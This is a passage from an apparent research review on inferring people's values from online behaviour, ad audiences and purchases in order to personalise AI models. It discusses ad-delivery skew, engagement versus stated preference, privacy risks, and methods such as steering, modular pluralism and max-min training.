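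OpenAI's o3 judged how well the answers suited 100 users, based on their earlier conversations. The figures are the share of comparisons won against ChatGPT's original answers:

| How the team trained the model | Without a persona when answering | With a persona |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 38.2% | 39.8% |
| Rewards that ignore the user | 52.7% | 54.2% |
| Rewards based on the persona | 61.0% | 62.3% |
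| Rewrites without the user's feedback | 52.5% | 54.6% |
| Rewrites guided by the user's feedback | 54.6% | 62.5% |

The team emphasises the 8.3-point gain from basing rewards on personas (61.0 against 52.7). But neither model had a persona when producing those answers, and providing one added only 1.3 points. The better model may have picked up clues from the current conversation. It may also have learned what most of these users like, since about 85% of a larger sample preferred a serious tone. The guided rewrites are better evidence that one model can hold several profiles, because the persona adds 7.9 points in that setting. Giving the model another user's persona would have been a stronger test.

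Follow-up messages are also noisy. Without a reward model to filter out bad rewrites, the gain in the team's overall user evaluation was 2.5 points instead of 23.4. Reward models learn from people's judgements, so this method still relies on the labels it is supposed to replace. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that using the content of users' feedback helped on short questions written for a test, but not on longer and more complex ones.

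### Purchases and browsing

Shops have far more information about individuals than Meta's ad records contain. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses 31,865 Amazon sessions from 3,526 people who had agreed to share their data. The model reads the current page and the shopper's earlier actions in that session, then predicts the next click, search or exit.

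DeepSeek-R1, the best model without special training, predicted the shopper's next action exactly 11.9% of the time. The small Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.3% to 17.3% after training on other sessions, with explanations that Claude had made up for each action. The researchers knew which sessions belonged to the same shopper but chose not to give the model her profile or earlier visits, so it learned what a typical visitor does next.

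*Customer-R1* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticises this "average-user" approach and adds a profile of each shopper. Its data come from *OPeRA* (2025), a dataset of shopping records and shoppers' own reasons for some of their actions. The filtered version has only 49 people and 527 sessions, but each person has a detailed persona based on surveys and interviews. Wang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate the recorded actions, then used reinforcement learning to reward exact matches, with larger rewards for actions that are harder to predict.

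| Persona in the prompt | Next action exactly right | Purchase or exit predicted (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| The shopper's own | 39.6% | 79.5 |
| None | 37.8% | 59.7 |
| Another shopper's | 28.9% | 48.4 |

On the 902 actions in the test set, the right persona led to 16 more correct predictions than no persona, which could be chance. The difference was larger for predictions of how sessions end, the decision a shop cares about most. For the next action, a wrong persona lowered accuracy much more than the right one raised it, so a system that gave the wrong persona to more than about one shopper in six would predict the next action better without personas.

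The drop with wrong personas shows that the model used the personas, but not necessarily as descriptions of what people care about. With 49 shoppers, if the same people appear in training and in the test, the model could use a persona to identify the shopper and predict from what that person did in training. Testing the model on new shoppers would show whether it relies on this.

Modecrua, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026), in *Large Behavior Model*, built profiles from purchases instead of interviews. They summarised the histories of 1,500 retail customers in text, including their price sensitivity, favourite categories and response to discounts. The same model can simulate any customer when given that customer's summary. They also trained small add-ons to the model's weights. Add-ons for individual customers could do better for people with 80 to 300 examples of past behaviour, but the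 team used one for each type of customer throughout because individual add-ons didn't work for people with little history. Developers who fit rewards to labels face the same trade-off between precision and having enough data.

Receipts don't record what a customer saw and left on the shelf, so the team picked products she hadn't bought and treated them as rejected, although she may never have seen them. Their most impressive result was 95.9% accuracy on a hard set of purchase decisions, against 73.4% for GPT-5.5, but the prompt included a line about how similar the product was to her earlier purchases. When the prompt contained no such evidence, the model did little better than guessing, so the training hadn't taught it much about what a customer would want beyond what the prompt said.

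In *ShopMind*, Hou, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that predicting actions directly from past behaviour misses differences between individuals. Their system simulates what a shopper believes, is unsure about and intends, and they use its output to train a second model to infer these mental states from behaviour. They report that the second model helps to predict clicks and measure what consumers value. However, the mental states in its training data are synthetic, and nobody has confirmed that real shoppers who behaved the same way had them.

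## When an action does not show what a person values

Suppose an ad about ocean pollution reaches an unusually large share of women in their thirties. To conclude from this that women of that age care about the oceans, a developer has to believe that they chose to see the ad, that they would stand by that choice on reflection, and that people who care less would have acted differently. ALPHA's records don't meet the first condition, because people don't choose which ads they see.

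### The platform picks the audience

Facebook runs an auction among advertisers whenever it has room to show someone an ad. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for what each ad is worth in that auction:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Facebook's guess at how likely a user is to click or take another action the advertiser wants. If an advertiser bids $1 per click and Facebook expects 2% of men and 1% of women to click, the bid is effectively worth 2 cents for a man and 1 cent for a woman. The ad will win more auctions for men, even if the advertiser asked to reach everyone.

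For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues spent over $8,500 on Facebook ads to measure this effect. They ran different ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so that the ads all faced the same competition. Facebook doesn't report viewers' race, so the team used voter records from North Carolina. They uploaded lists of white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another, then inferred viewers' race from the region where each ad appeared.

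| Ad | Who saw it |
|---|---|
| Bodybuilding | Over 75% men |
| Cosmetics | Over 90% women |
| Jobs in the lumber industry | 90% men, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier jobs | 85% women |
| Taxi driver jobs | 75% Black |

These figures alone don't show that Facebook's guesses were wrong, because men may really be more interested in bodybuilding. But the team also found that Facebook was guessing before anyone had reacted. They took photographs that would stereotypically appeal to men or to women and made them 98% transparent, so users saw a blank white square but Facebook's software could still detect what the picture showed. When the target was all American users, the audience was about 60% men for the invisible "male" pictures and about 45% men for the invisible "female" ones.

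The daily budget also affected who saw an ad. Identical ads reached audiences of over 55% men when the budget was very low and under 45% men when it was high, probably because other advertisers compete harder for women and an advertiser with little money loses those auctions. ALPHA's data include some very cheap ads, whose audiences may look more male for this reason alone.

Ads can even reach more people in the group that is less interested in them. Ali and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lambrecht and Tucker in which ads promoting science and technology reached more men than women, although women were more likely to click on such ads.

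Other audits have found similar patterns. *Auditing for discrimination in algorithms delivering job ads* (2021) compared ads for jobs that require the same qualifications. In one pair, described in Reuters' *Study flags gender bias in Facebook's ads tools* (2021), a Facebook ad for delivery work at Instacart reached mostly women, while one for Domino's Pizza reached mostly men. In *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with an American state agency that used Google ads to promote help for small businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but Google consistently showed the ads to more users it labelled as male than as female.

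A model trained on ALPHA's ad audiences would learn what Facebook assumes about each group, including stereotypes, rather than how members of the group reacted. The best defence of ALPHA is that these assumptions are partly based on real behaviour, since Facebook learns from what people clicked on before. Corpus and Koenecke name real differences in how often groups engage as one of three main causes of skewed delivery, along with predicted relevance and competition between advertisers. Political ads make up much of ALPHA's data, and Rieke, Bogen and colleagues mention a related finding in *Discrimination Through Optimization* that the price of reaching a user depends on whether Facebook predicts that the user's politics match the ad. This would make audiences a better guide to a group's politics.

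### Why dividing by population doesn't help

To see what ALPHA's census correction leaves in, it helps to split its ratio into two parts:

audience share / population share = (eligible share / population share) × (audience share / eligible share)

The eligible share comes from a 2022 settlement between Meta and the US Department of Justice over housing ads. The calculation covers all users who fit the advertiser's targeting and every ad impression they received in the past 30 days, from any advertiser. The eligible share is the fraction of those impressions that went to the group in question.

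Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population, has an eligible share of 20%, and receives 30% of the ad's impressions. ALPHA's ratio is 3.0. A factor of 2.0 comes from the advertiser's targeting and the time group members spend on the platform, and the remaining factor of 1.5 comes from the auction. The group could dislike the ad and still have a ratio of 3.0.

If Meta published the eligible share for each ad, a developer could remove the factor of 2.0. The remaining factor of 1.5 would still combine the effects of Facebook's click predictions, the advertiser's budget and its competitors' bids.

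*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's system for correcting ad delivery, which brings the audience of American housing ads closer to the demographic mix of eligible users. When Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of otherwise identical ads with and without it, the system worked as intended, but it lowered the number of people reached by about 10% on average and raised the cost of reaching them by 12%. Its effect was much weaker for job and credit ads, where Meta applies it voluntarily. The audience for a hair product ad was 60–65% Black without the correction, 55–60% when the team labelled it as a job or credit ad, and 43–44% when they labelled it as a housing ad.

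This kind of correction helps people looking for a flat, but it makes an ad's audience useless as a sign of interest. If the correction worked perfectly, every housing ad would have an audience/eligible ratio of 1, whatever people thought of the ad.

A developer who wants to learn what people care about needs to know how they reacted, relative to how many of them saw the ad. With invented numbers:

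| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw the ad | 900 | 100 |
| People who clicked | 45 | 10 |
| Share of the audience | 90% | 10% |
| Click rate | 5% | 10% |

This ad is for women, judging by its audience, but the men who saw it were twice as likely to click as the women. Facebook gives advertisers these numbers for their own ads, broken down by age, gender and location. A large company could therefore use its own campaigns to build a better version of ALPHA's data, though on a much narrower range of subjects.

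Click rates are also flawed, because Facebook may have picked the 100 men it thought most likely to click, in which case other men would be less interested. The cleanest solution is to show the ad to a random sample of the target audience, which would make the reactions of different groups comparable. Ali and colleagues suggest this as one way to prevent discrimination.

### Engagement and considered preference

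Even a viewer chosen at random may regret what she clicked on. Social media companies have much more experience with this problem than AI developers, because they have long ranked posts by how likely users are to engage with them.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compares what Twitter users engaged with to what they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from, and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

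Twitter's algorithm showed people more emotional tweets and more hostility towards their political opponents, and left them feeling worse about those opponents. Participants did not prefer the political tweets it picked. Yet Twitter's randomised experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. A developer who inferred values from time spent would conclude that users prefer the algorithm's selection, including its political tweets.

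Each participant rated both sets of tweets, so differences between people can't explain the result. But the participants were crowdworkers who all used the same browser, and the study covers Twitter at only one point in time.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of users whose impulses conflict with what they want. In a much simpler version with invented numbers, a user opens an app that has five posts she is glad to read, each worth 1 to her. After the fifth, and after each worthless post that follows, she keeps scrolling on impulse with probability p, so she reads p/(1 − p) worthless posts on average. Each post, good or worthless, takes time she values at 0.2.

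| p | Posts she reads | What the visit is worth to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 3.8 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 2.2 |
| 0.95 | 24 | 0.2 |
| 0.97 | 37 | −2.5 |

As the company makes the app harder to put down, engagement rises and the user gets less out of each visit. Between the last two rows, the visit stops being worth her time, and if she realises this, she deletes the app. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, changes to a platform also steadily raise engagement until users abruptly quit.

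But engagement can also rise because the app has improved. With 13 good posts and p = 0.5, she would read 14 posts on average, as in the second row, but the visit would be worth 10.2 instead of 2.2. She reads the same number of posts in both cases, so we can't tell from that number which change the company made.

Some actions are better evidence of a person's values than others. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about the 19 values in Schwartz's theory. They labelled the values in posts with a language model and used Spearman's rank correlation to compare these with each person's own ranking.

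| Posts that users… | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Received from accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People seem to repost and like what fits their values, but they often reply in order to argue. Epstein and colleagues suspect that this is why X's algorithm tends to promote posts that go against users' values, with a score of −0.15 overall. Code that Twitter released in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If an angry reply leads the algorithm to show more posts like the one that provoked it, users will see more posts that make them angry.

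This explanation is untested, and there is little data on replies. The 961 actions in the analysis came from only 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement. A second study by the same team again found that the algorithm's choices fit Democrats' values worse, but the score for Republicans was slightly positive. Still, a developer who treats likes, shares and comments as one kind of signal is probably mixing approval with disapproval.

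### What people say and what they do

The ALPHA team cites Fazio and Zanna's *Direct Experience and Attitude–Behavior Consistency* (1981) to support learning attitudes from actions. That work is part of a long argument among psychologists, and it doesn't show that attitudes can generally be inferred from actions.

The argument goes back to Richard LaPiere's *Attitudes vs. Actions* (1934). LaPiere, a white sociologist, travelled across the United States with a Chinese couple at a time of widespread prejudice. They visited 251 hotels and restaurants, and only one refused them. Six months later he wrote to ask these businesses whether they would accept Chinese guests, and over 90% of the 128 that answered said no.

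LaPiere's study is less decisive than it looks, because the person who answered the letter may not have been the person at the desk. LaPiere also asked in the letter about Chinese people in general, whereas the staff met a pleasant, well-dressed couple accompanied by a white man. Even so, a developer who had only the hotels' records would have inferred that the owners had no prejudice, which their letters contradict.

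In *Attitudes versus Actions* (1969), Allan Wicker reviewed dozens of later studies and found that the correlation between attitudes and behaviour was rarely above 0.30 and often close to zero. Stephen Kraus's meta-analysis of 88 studies, *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (1995), found a higher average correlation of 0.38.

To get a sense of these numbers, suppose that a developer knows whether someone donates more or less than the typical person and wants to guess whether she cares more or less than the typical person about the cause. If both follow a bell curve, the guess is right with probability

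1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation. This comes to 60% for Wicker's 0.30 and 62% for Kraus's 0.38, against 50% for tossing a coin. A single action is therefore weak evidence about one person, though it may be useful when a developer has millions of people to average over.

Fazio and Zanna argued that attitudes predict behaviour better when people formed them through direct experience, and Kraus's review supports this. The review also found a stronger link for attitudes that people hold with certainty and that stay stable over time. Someone who has cared for a parent with dementia probably acts more consistently on her views about care homes than someone who has only read about care homes.

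An action also reveals more about an attitude when the attitude is about that specific action. Davidson and Jaccard (1979), in *Variables That Moderate the Attitude–Behavior Relation*, asked women about contraception and checked two years later whether they had used the pill. Pill use correlated at 0.08 with their attitude to birth control in general and at 0.57 with their attitude to using the pill in the next two years. Broad values are therefore harder to infer, because the more general the attitude, the less any one action reveals about it.

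Several different actions together reveal more. If each of n actions has a correlation of r with the attitude, and any two of them have a correlation of c with each other, then their total has a correlation of

r × √n / √(1 + (n − 1) × c)

Ten actions with r = 0.3 and c = 0.15, such as cycling to work, eating less meat and joining a campaign, give 0.62. Ten purchases of the same washing powder might have c = 0.9, which gives only 0.31. Records of many kinds of behaviour by the same person are therefore far more useful than a long record of one habit.

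ALPHA's records don't link any two actions to the same person, and no one in this debate, including Fazio and Zanna, would have counted appearing in an ad's audience as behaviour.

### Little money and few options

People can also act against their values because the alternative is too expensive or doesn't exist. Suppose two shoppers both value the environmental benefit of a green washing powder at 1, and it costs €1 more than the ordinary one. The first has a comfortable income, and losing a euro matters 0.5 to her. For the second, who is short of money, it matters 2. With β = 1, the choice model gives

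P(green) = σ(1 − 0.5) = 62% for the first and σ(1 − 2) = 27% for the second

If both powders cost the same, each person would pick the green one 73% of the time. But a method that ignores price would infer that the first person likes the green powder and the second dislikes it.

When the local shop doesn't stock green washing powder, the village has no bus, or the only employer in town makes weapons, a record of what someone did doesn't show what they would have chosen with more options.

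Developers can correct for constraints they know about, for example by adding income as well as price to the choice model. When they don't know what someone could afford or reach, it is safest to infer nothing from what that person didn't do.

Asking people what they would prefer only partly helps. Jon Elster argued in *Sour Grapes* (1983) that people often adapt their wishes to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A woman who never expected to go to university may sincerely say that she has no interest in it.

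Behavioural profiles best cover the people who do the most online, so poor people may be missing from the data altogether. Corpus and Koenecke point out that users to whom Google can't assign a gender are more likely to have few online records, which is more common among people with low incomes.

### From groups to their members

A pattern among groups can disappear or reverse among their members, so ALPHA's regional correlation of 0.87 does not establish that people who see a certain ad tend to share its message.

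Here are three invented regions of 100 people each, with an ad about climate change:

| | Saw the ad | Concerned about climate | Concerned, among those who saw it | Concerned, among those who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Region 1** | 20 | 30 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 28 of 80 (35%) |
| **Region 2** | 50 | 50 | 20 of 50 (40%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| **Region 3** | 80 | 70 | 54 of 80 (68%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
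| **All** | 150 | 150 | 76 of 150 (51%) | 74 of 150 (49%) |

Across the regions, concern rises with the share of people who saw the ad, and the correlation is perfect. Across all 300 people, seeing the ad and being concerned are almost uncorrelated. Within every region, people who saw the ad were less concerned than those who didn't. This could happen if the campaign bought more ads in regions where people care about the climate, while the platform showed them mostly to heavy users, who happened to care less.

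*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (W. S. Robinson, 1950) describes a real case from the 1930 US census. States with more immigrants had lower illiteracy (a correlation of −0.53), but immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate than people born in the country (a correlation of 0.12 among individuals). Immigrants had tended to settle in states where more of the other residents could read.

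This objection is weaker against ALPHA than it first appears, because ALPHA's survey tests also compare the model's answers with those of groups. If a developer only wants to predict how Oregon as a whole would answer a question, it doesn't matter which Oregonians saw the ad. It would be a mistake, though, for a product to treat the regional pattern as a user's own opinion because she is a 30-year-old woman in Oregon. Wu and Bodhwani recommend using demographic labels to define a population and check a model against it, not to infer what any one member thinks.

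To study individuals, researchers need actions and survey answers from the same people. Epstein and colleagues had both for X users, because their participants agreed to install an extension and fill in a questionnaire.

### Privacy and persuasion

A profile that links one person's actions to her values can reveal things she never chose to share, a risk that ALPHA's group totals mostly avoid. *Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used volunteers' Facebook likes and questionnaire answers. Given one Democrat and one Republican, a simple model using only the likes could tell which was which 85% of the time. For a gay man and a straight man, the figure was 88%. Few of the likes the model relied on were obviously connected to the trait.

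Wrong profiles also do harm. Corpus and Koenecke cite studies in which demographic labels from data brokers, companies that trade in personal data, were less accurate than a coin toss. Ali and colleagues note that Facebook let users remove some of the interests it had inferred, but not its conclusions about what they *weren't* interested in. If Facebook decides that someone wouldn't want to work in a lumber yard, she won't see the job ad or know that she missed it.

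Refusing to collect sensitive data can make unfair treatment harder to detect, because auditors need that data. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) shows that when auditors have to guess people's race, their errors can hide a real skew in ad delivery.

A profile of what someone cares about is also useful to anyone who wants to persuade them. The connection is unusually direct in ALPHA, where most training examples are about making ads more persuasive or adapting them to an audience segment. If a developer uses such a model to represent women over 55 fairly, an advertiser might use the same model to sell them something.

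It is uncertain how much profiles help persuaders. For *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues ran Facebook ads that reached over 3.5 million people. Ads that matched a personality trait inferred from users' likes got up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than ads that didn't. But Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook had decided who within each target group saw each ad, so the matched and mismatched ads may have reached different kinds of people. The platform's choice of audience makes values hard to measure for the same reason.

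Developers can reduce these risks by asking for permission, keeping profiles in a form that people can read and delete, and using a profile only for the purpose its owner agreed to. Permission given once for a shopping study shouldn't cover political messages five years later.

### Correcting one source with another

Surveys and pairwise labels can also misrepresent what people value, so a conflict with them does not prove that an action is misleading. LaPiere's hotel owners may have told him what they thought respectable hotel owners should say, and someone who tells researchers she wants fewer angry posts may be describing the person she would like to be.

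A small number of answers can still help a developer to interpret a large number of actions. Suppose that a platform asks a sample of users whether they want more posts like one they have just acted on, and gets these invented results:

| What the user did | Wanted more posts like it |
|---|---|
| Reposted it | 85% |
| Liked it | 80% |
| Looked at it for two minutes | 55% |
| Replied to it | 40% |

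The platform can train a model to predict the survey answer from the action and the post, then apply the model to the millions of posts it never asked about. A repost would count as strong approval and a reply as mild disapproval. Milli and colleagues report that 18 experts from seven large platforms met to discuss such methods and agreed that many platforms already use survey answers this way and that doing so can keep users coming back. Engagement still has far more influence than survey answers on what people see, partly because answers are much rarer than clicks. The method assumes that people who answer surveys resemble those who ignore them.

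Following people's stated wishes also has drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by how much participants said they valued them, anger and hostility fell, but people might also have seen more posts that agreed with their existing views.

ALPHA's team could apply the same idea to advertising. They could show a few hundred ads to random samples of volunteers in each segment, record who clicked, and ask everyone who saw an ad whether they agreed with its message. Comparing the answers with the ads' original audiences would show how much those audiences reflect people's views and how much they reflect the choices of Meta and its advertisers.

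## How a model answers once it has several profiles

Separate profiles protect a minority only if the rule for using them does. Suppose 70% of people value answer x at 1 and answer y at 0, and the other 30% value y at 1 and x at 0. Everyone values a compromise, z, at 0.6. A developer with two perfectly accurate profiles could follow any of these rules:

| Rule | What the model gives | Value to the majority | Value to the minority | Average |
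|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the average | x | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Maximise the worst-off group's value | z | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Follow each user's profile | x or y | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Match population shares | x 70% of the time, y 30% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.58 |

The first rule leaves the minority with nothing. It would pick the compromise only if the majority were smaller than 60%, whereas the second rule picks it regardless of group size. Matching population shares has the lowest average, because many people get the other group's answer.

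Following each user's profile easily performs best here, but only because the table is based on the assumption that the model knows who is asking and can give different people different answers. If a council asks for one public notice about car-free streets, everybody will read the same text.

### Prompts and steering

The simplest way to use a profile is to put it in the prompt. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that this works better with the two values that matter most for the request than with all 19. Their system leaves a request unchanged if none of the values is relevant. In a sample of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, they found a tension between values in 25% of the requests for personal advice, so most such requests may not need a profile.

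Using one classifier to decide which values are relevant for everybody is a weakness, because one person may see a question about flying to visit a parent as a climate question while another may see only a family matter.

With activation steering, a developer can push the model's internal activity towards several values at once by adding several directions:

h′ = h + α₁d₁ + … + α_K d_K

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the text at some point inside the model, d_k is the direction for value k, and α_k sets how far to push h in that direction. A developer might set each α_k to the priority that the user gives that value. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) instead uses α = Hw, where w lists the user's priorities and H is a table that converts them into the α_k.

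The conversion matters because a push towards one value can also change another. Suppose that pushing one unit towards tradition also raises conformity by 0.4. To raise tradition alone, a user would then need a push of 1 towards tradition and −0.4 towards conformity, if the conformity direction affects nothing else.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that using more than two directions tended to dilute each one and make the text less coherent. Steering alone matched users' values slightly less well than the short prompt (0.336 against 0.372), but the two worked better together. When both were used, GPT-4o's score for the logic of the advice fell to 2.78 out of 5 for personally focused values, such as achievement and power, though GPT-4o may partly have been penalising the values themselves. People rated the logic of another personalised method at 3.88, while GPT-4o rated it at 3.41.

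### Combining several answers

A system can also write a separate text for each viewpoint and combine them afterwards. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, introduced this approach for all three kinds of pluralism. They trained six small language models on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. Each of these specialists comments on a question, and a larger main model uses the comments in one of three ways:

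- For Overton pluralism, it summarises all of them.
- For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best fits the requested view and bases its answer on it.
- For distributional pluralism, it answers once with each comment in its prompt, and the system averages the resulting probabilities using a weight for each community.

The main model can be a commercial one, because the method needs only its output and probabilities. Adding the specialists raised ChatGPT's accuracy at predicting a demographic group's most common survey answer from 53.1% to 56.4%. It also reduced the distance between ChatGPT's answers and those of people in various countries from 0.435 to 0.316, where 0 would be a perfect match.

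A model's answer may not reflect a community even when that community has its own specialist. On average, only 51% of the specialists' comments were recognisable in the final text, and about a third of its sentences came from none of the comments. Adding a specialist for Asian or African culture reduced the distance for two countries on each continent by 5.2% and 6.7% respectively. These gains are small, but the team made them without retraining anything else.

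*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the specialists with a single model, steered in a different direction for each comment. For each question, a program ranks 31 values by relevance and keeps six. The 31 include Schwartz's ten original values, moral theories such as utilitarianism, and non-Western ideas such as karma and face. The model writes one comment for each selected value, so no comment is steered in conflicting directions. A main model then combines the comments in the three ways that Feng and colleagues defined.

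The team measured what percentage of the relevant values each method's answers covered in a set of health dilemmas. Ethos, one of the rivals, prompts a model to play different roles. These are the results for four of the seven main models:

| Main model | On its own | Modular Pluralism | Ethos | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (13B) | 19.4% | 14.8% | 22.3% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 18.9% | 24.5% | 25.4% | 30.7% |
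| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 32.4% | 22.3% | 44.3% | 36.5% |
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 18.1% | 21.1% | 34.9% |

VISPA covered the most values with five of the seven models, but no method covered even half of the values. With six of the seven models, Modular Pluralism covered fewer values than the main model did alone. Its specialist models had been trained on political news and Reddit, so they probably produced little that was relevant to medicine.

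Choosing relevant values raised coverage only slightly. By my calculation from the figures for six of the main models, average coverage was 36.7% with the six selected values and 34.7% with six chosen at random. One dilemma is about destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies from dying of cancer. Its reference list includes property rights and environmental protection, but the program selected benevolence, justice, virtue ethics, harmfulness, utilitarianism and achievement.

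VISPA's advantage in matching populations is also uncertain. Zheng and colleagues report a distance of 0.25 for VISPA and 0.56 for Modular Pluralism on Feng and colleagues' own datasets. But Feng and colleagues had reported about 0.22 and 0.30 for Modular Pluralism on the two datasets, with the same main model. Differences in how the two teams ran or measured Modular Pluralism may account for most of the gap.

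### How weights mislead

When a system averages the answers of several components, it computes

P(answer) = w₁P₁(answer) + … + w_K P_K(answer), with weights that add up to 1

Feng and colleagues suggest setting the weights from population figures, such as the shares of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents. This works if every person belongs to exactly one component. But VISPA's components are values, and a census can't provide population shares for them because the same person may care about both justice and benevolence.

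Wu and Bodhwani point out that giving every profile equal weight isn't neutral, because the result depends on how the developer divides up the viewpoints. With one secular and one religious profile, each gets half the weight. If the developer splits the secular profile into "secular, urban" and "secular, rural", secular views get two-thirds of the weight, even if both new profiles give the same answers as the old one.

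*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) deals with the same problem for answers. It calls a training method robust if adding a near-copy of an existing answer doesn't change the reward function much. A developer could test profiles the same way, by duplicating one and checking whether the system's output changes. Population weights pass this test if the two copies share the original's weight.

The right weights also depend on the purpose. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish the goal of estimating how common each view is from the goals of giving minorities more access or improving the position of the worst-served group. A pollster needs the true shares, but someone preparing for a public debate may want a neglected argument in full.

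### Training for the worst-off group

Having proved that one reward can't serve every group perfectly, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed training the model to

maximise (lowest average reward of any group) − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is the second rule in the opening example, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the model to raise that group's reward. Copying a profile has no effect, because duplicating an entry in a list doesn't change its lowest value.

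In the film-review experiment, where ordinary training had ignored the minority's wish for concise text, the max-min model wrote reviews that were both positive and concise. The team also tested a 7-billion-parameter model, Tulu 2, on three pairs of groups with conflicting tastes. GPT-4 played the users and judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won against the original Tulu 2, with the majority's figure first and the minority's second:

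| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| One reward, equal groups | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| One reward, ten to one | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

When the majority supplied ten times as much data, ordinary training left the minority worse off than no training. In a separate test on the first pair, the single reward model predicted only 42% of the minority's choices, worse than guessing. Max-min training raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points without making the majority worse off.

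However, the max-min model appears to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group. The second row is therefore a fairer comparison, and there the minority's advantage shrinks to 8, 2 and 3 points. Much of the benefit may have come from balanced data instead of the max-min rule. The test used 50 prompts, so each percentage has a standard error of roughly 7 points.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) examines whether max-min training stays fair when there is little data from the minority. It proposes learning the traits that groups share from everyone's data, so that the minority's labels are needed only for what sets it apart. *MPO* (2025) describes training against several competing rewards as unstable and says it takes a lot of computation. It proposes combining models already aligned with different preferences instead.

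Max-min training also has to compare rewards between groups, which pairwise labels don't allow. Adding ten to every score in one group's reward model wouldn't change its predictions, but it would make the group look so well off that the algorithm might never help it. Developers could instead measure each group's gain over the starting model, but this wouldn't show whether a one-point gain means as much to one group as to another.

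A tiny group with extreme preferences can also determine the result. Suppose the opening example had a third group, making up 1% of the population, that values x and y at 0, the compromise z at 0.1 and a vague non-answer at 0.3. If everyone else values the non-answer at 0.2, the lowest value any group gives it is 0.2, compared with 0.1 for z. The max-min rule therefore gives everyone the non-answer, and 99% of people lose two-thirds of the value they would have got from z.

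Another approach changes what each answer is compared with during training. In group relative policy optimisation, a common training method, the model writes several answers and learns from how each one scores relative to that batch. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, instead compare each answer with the rewards that the same preference group has given before. Suppose a group's past rewards average 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the current batch averages 0.5. An answer that gets 0.5 from this group would count as average under the usual method, but as two standard deviations above average under theirs. They report faster learning and higher rewards.

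Even a perfect profile can have little effect if the starting model favours the majority. Suppose the starting model gives x 99 times as often as y, and a developer tunes it for one user who values y at 1 and x at 0. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the tuned model still gives y only 7% of the time. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises this problem and addresses it by teaching the model about differing preferences in the earlier imitation stage as well.

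### Choosing a profile for a user

The user can state which profile she wants, the system can infer it, or the system can draw one at random from the population. Halpern and colleagues suggest random draws for creative work such as stories and images, where variety is useful.

Letting users choose a profile gives them the most control, provided the menu includes one they recognise and they can change their choice later. But most people won't read through a list of moral outlooks before asking a routine question, so developers will be tempted to infer the profile.

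In the opening example, a correct guess is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one 0, and the compromise 0.6. The system should therefore act on its guess only if it is more than 60% sure. If a short question would settle the matter but annoy the user enough to subtract 0.05, asking is worth 0.95, which is better than acting on any guess that is less than 95% certain.

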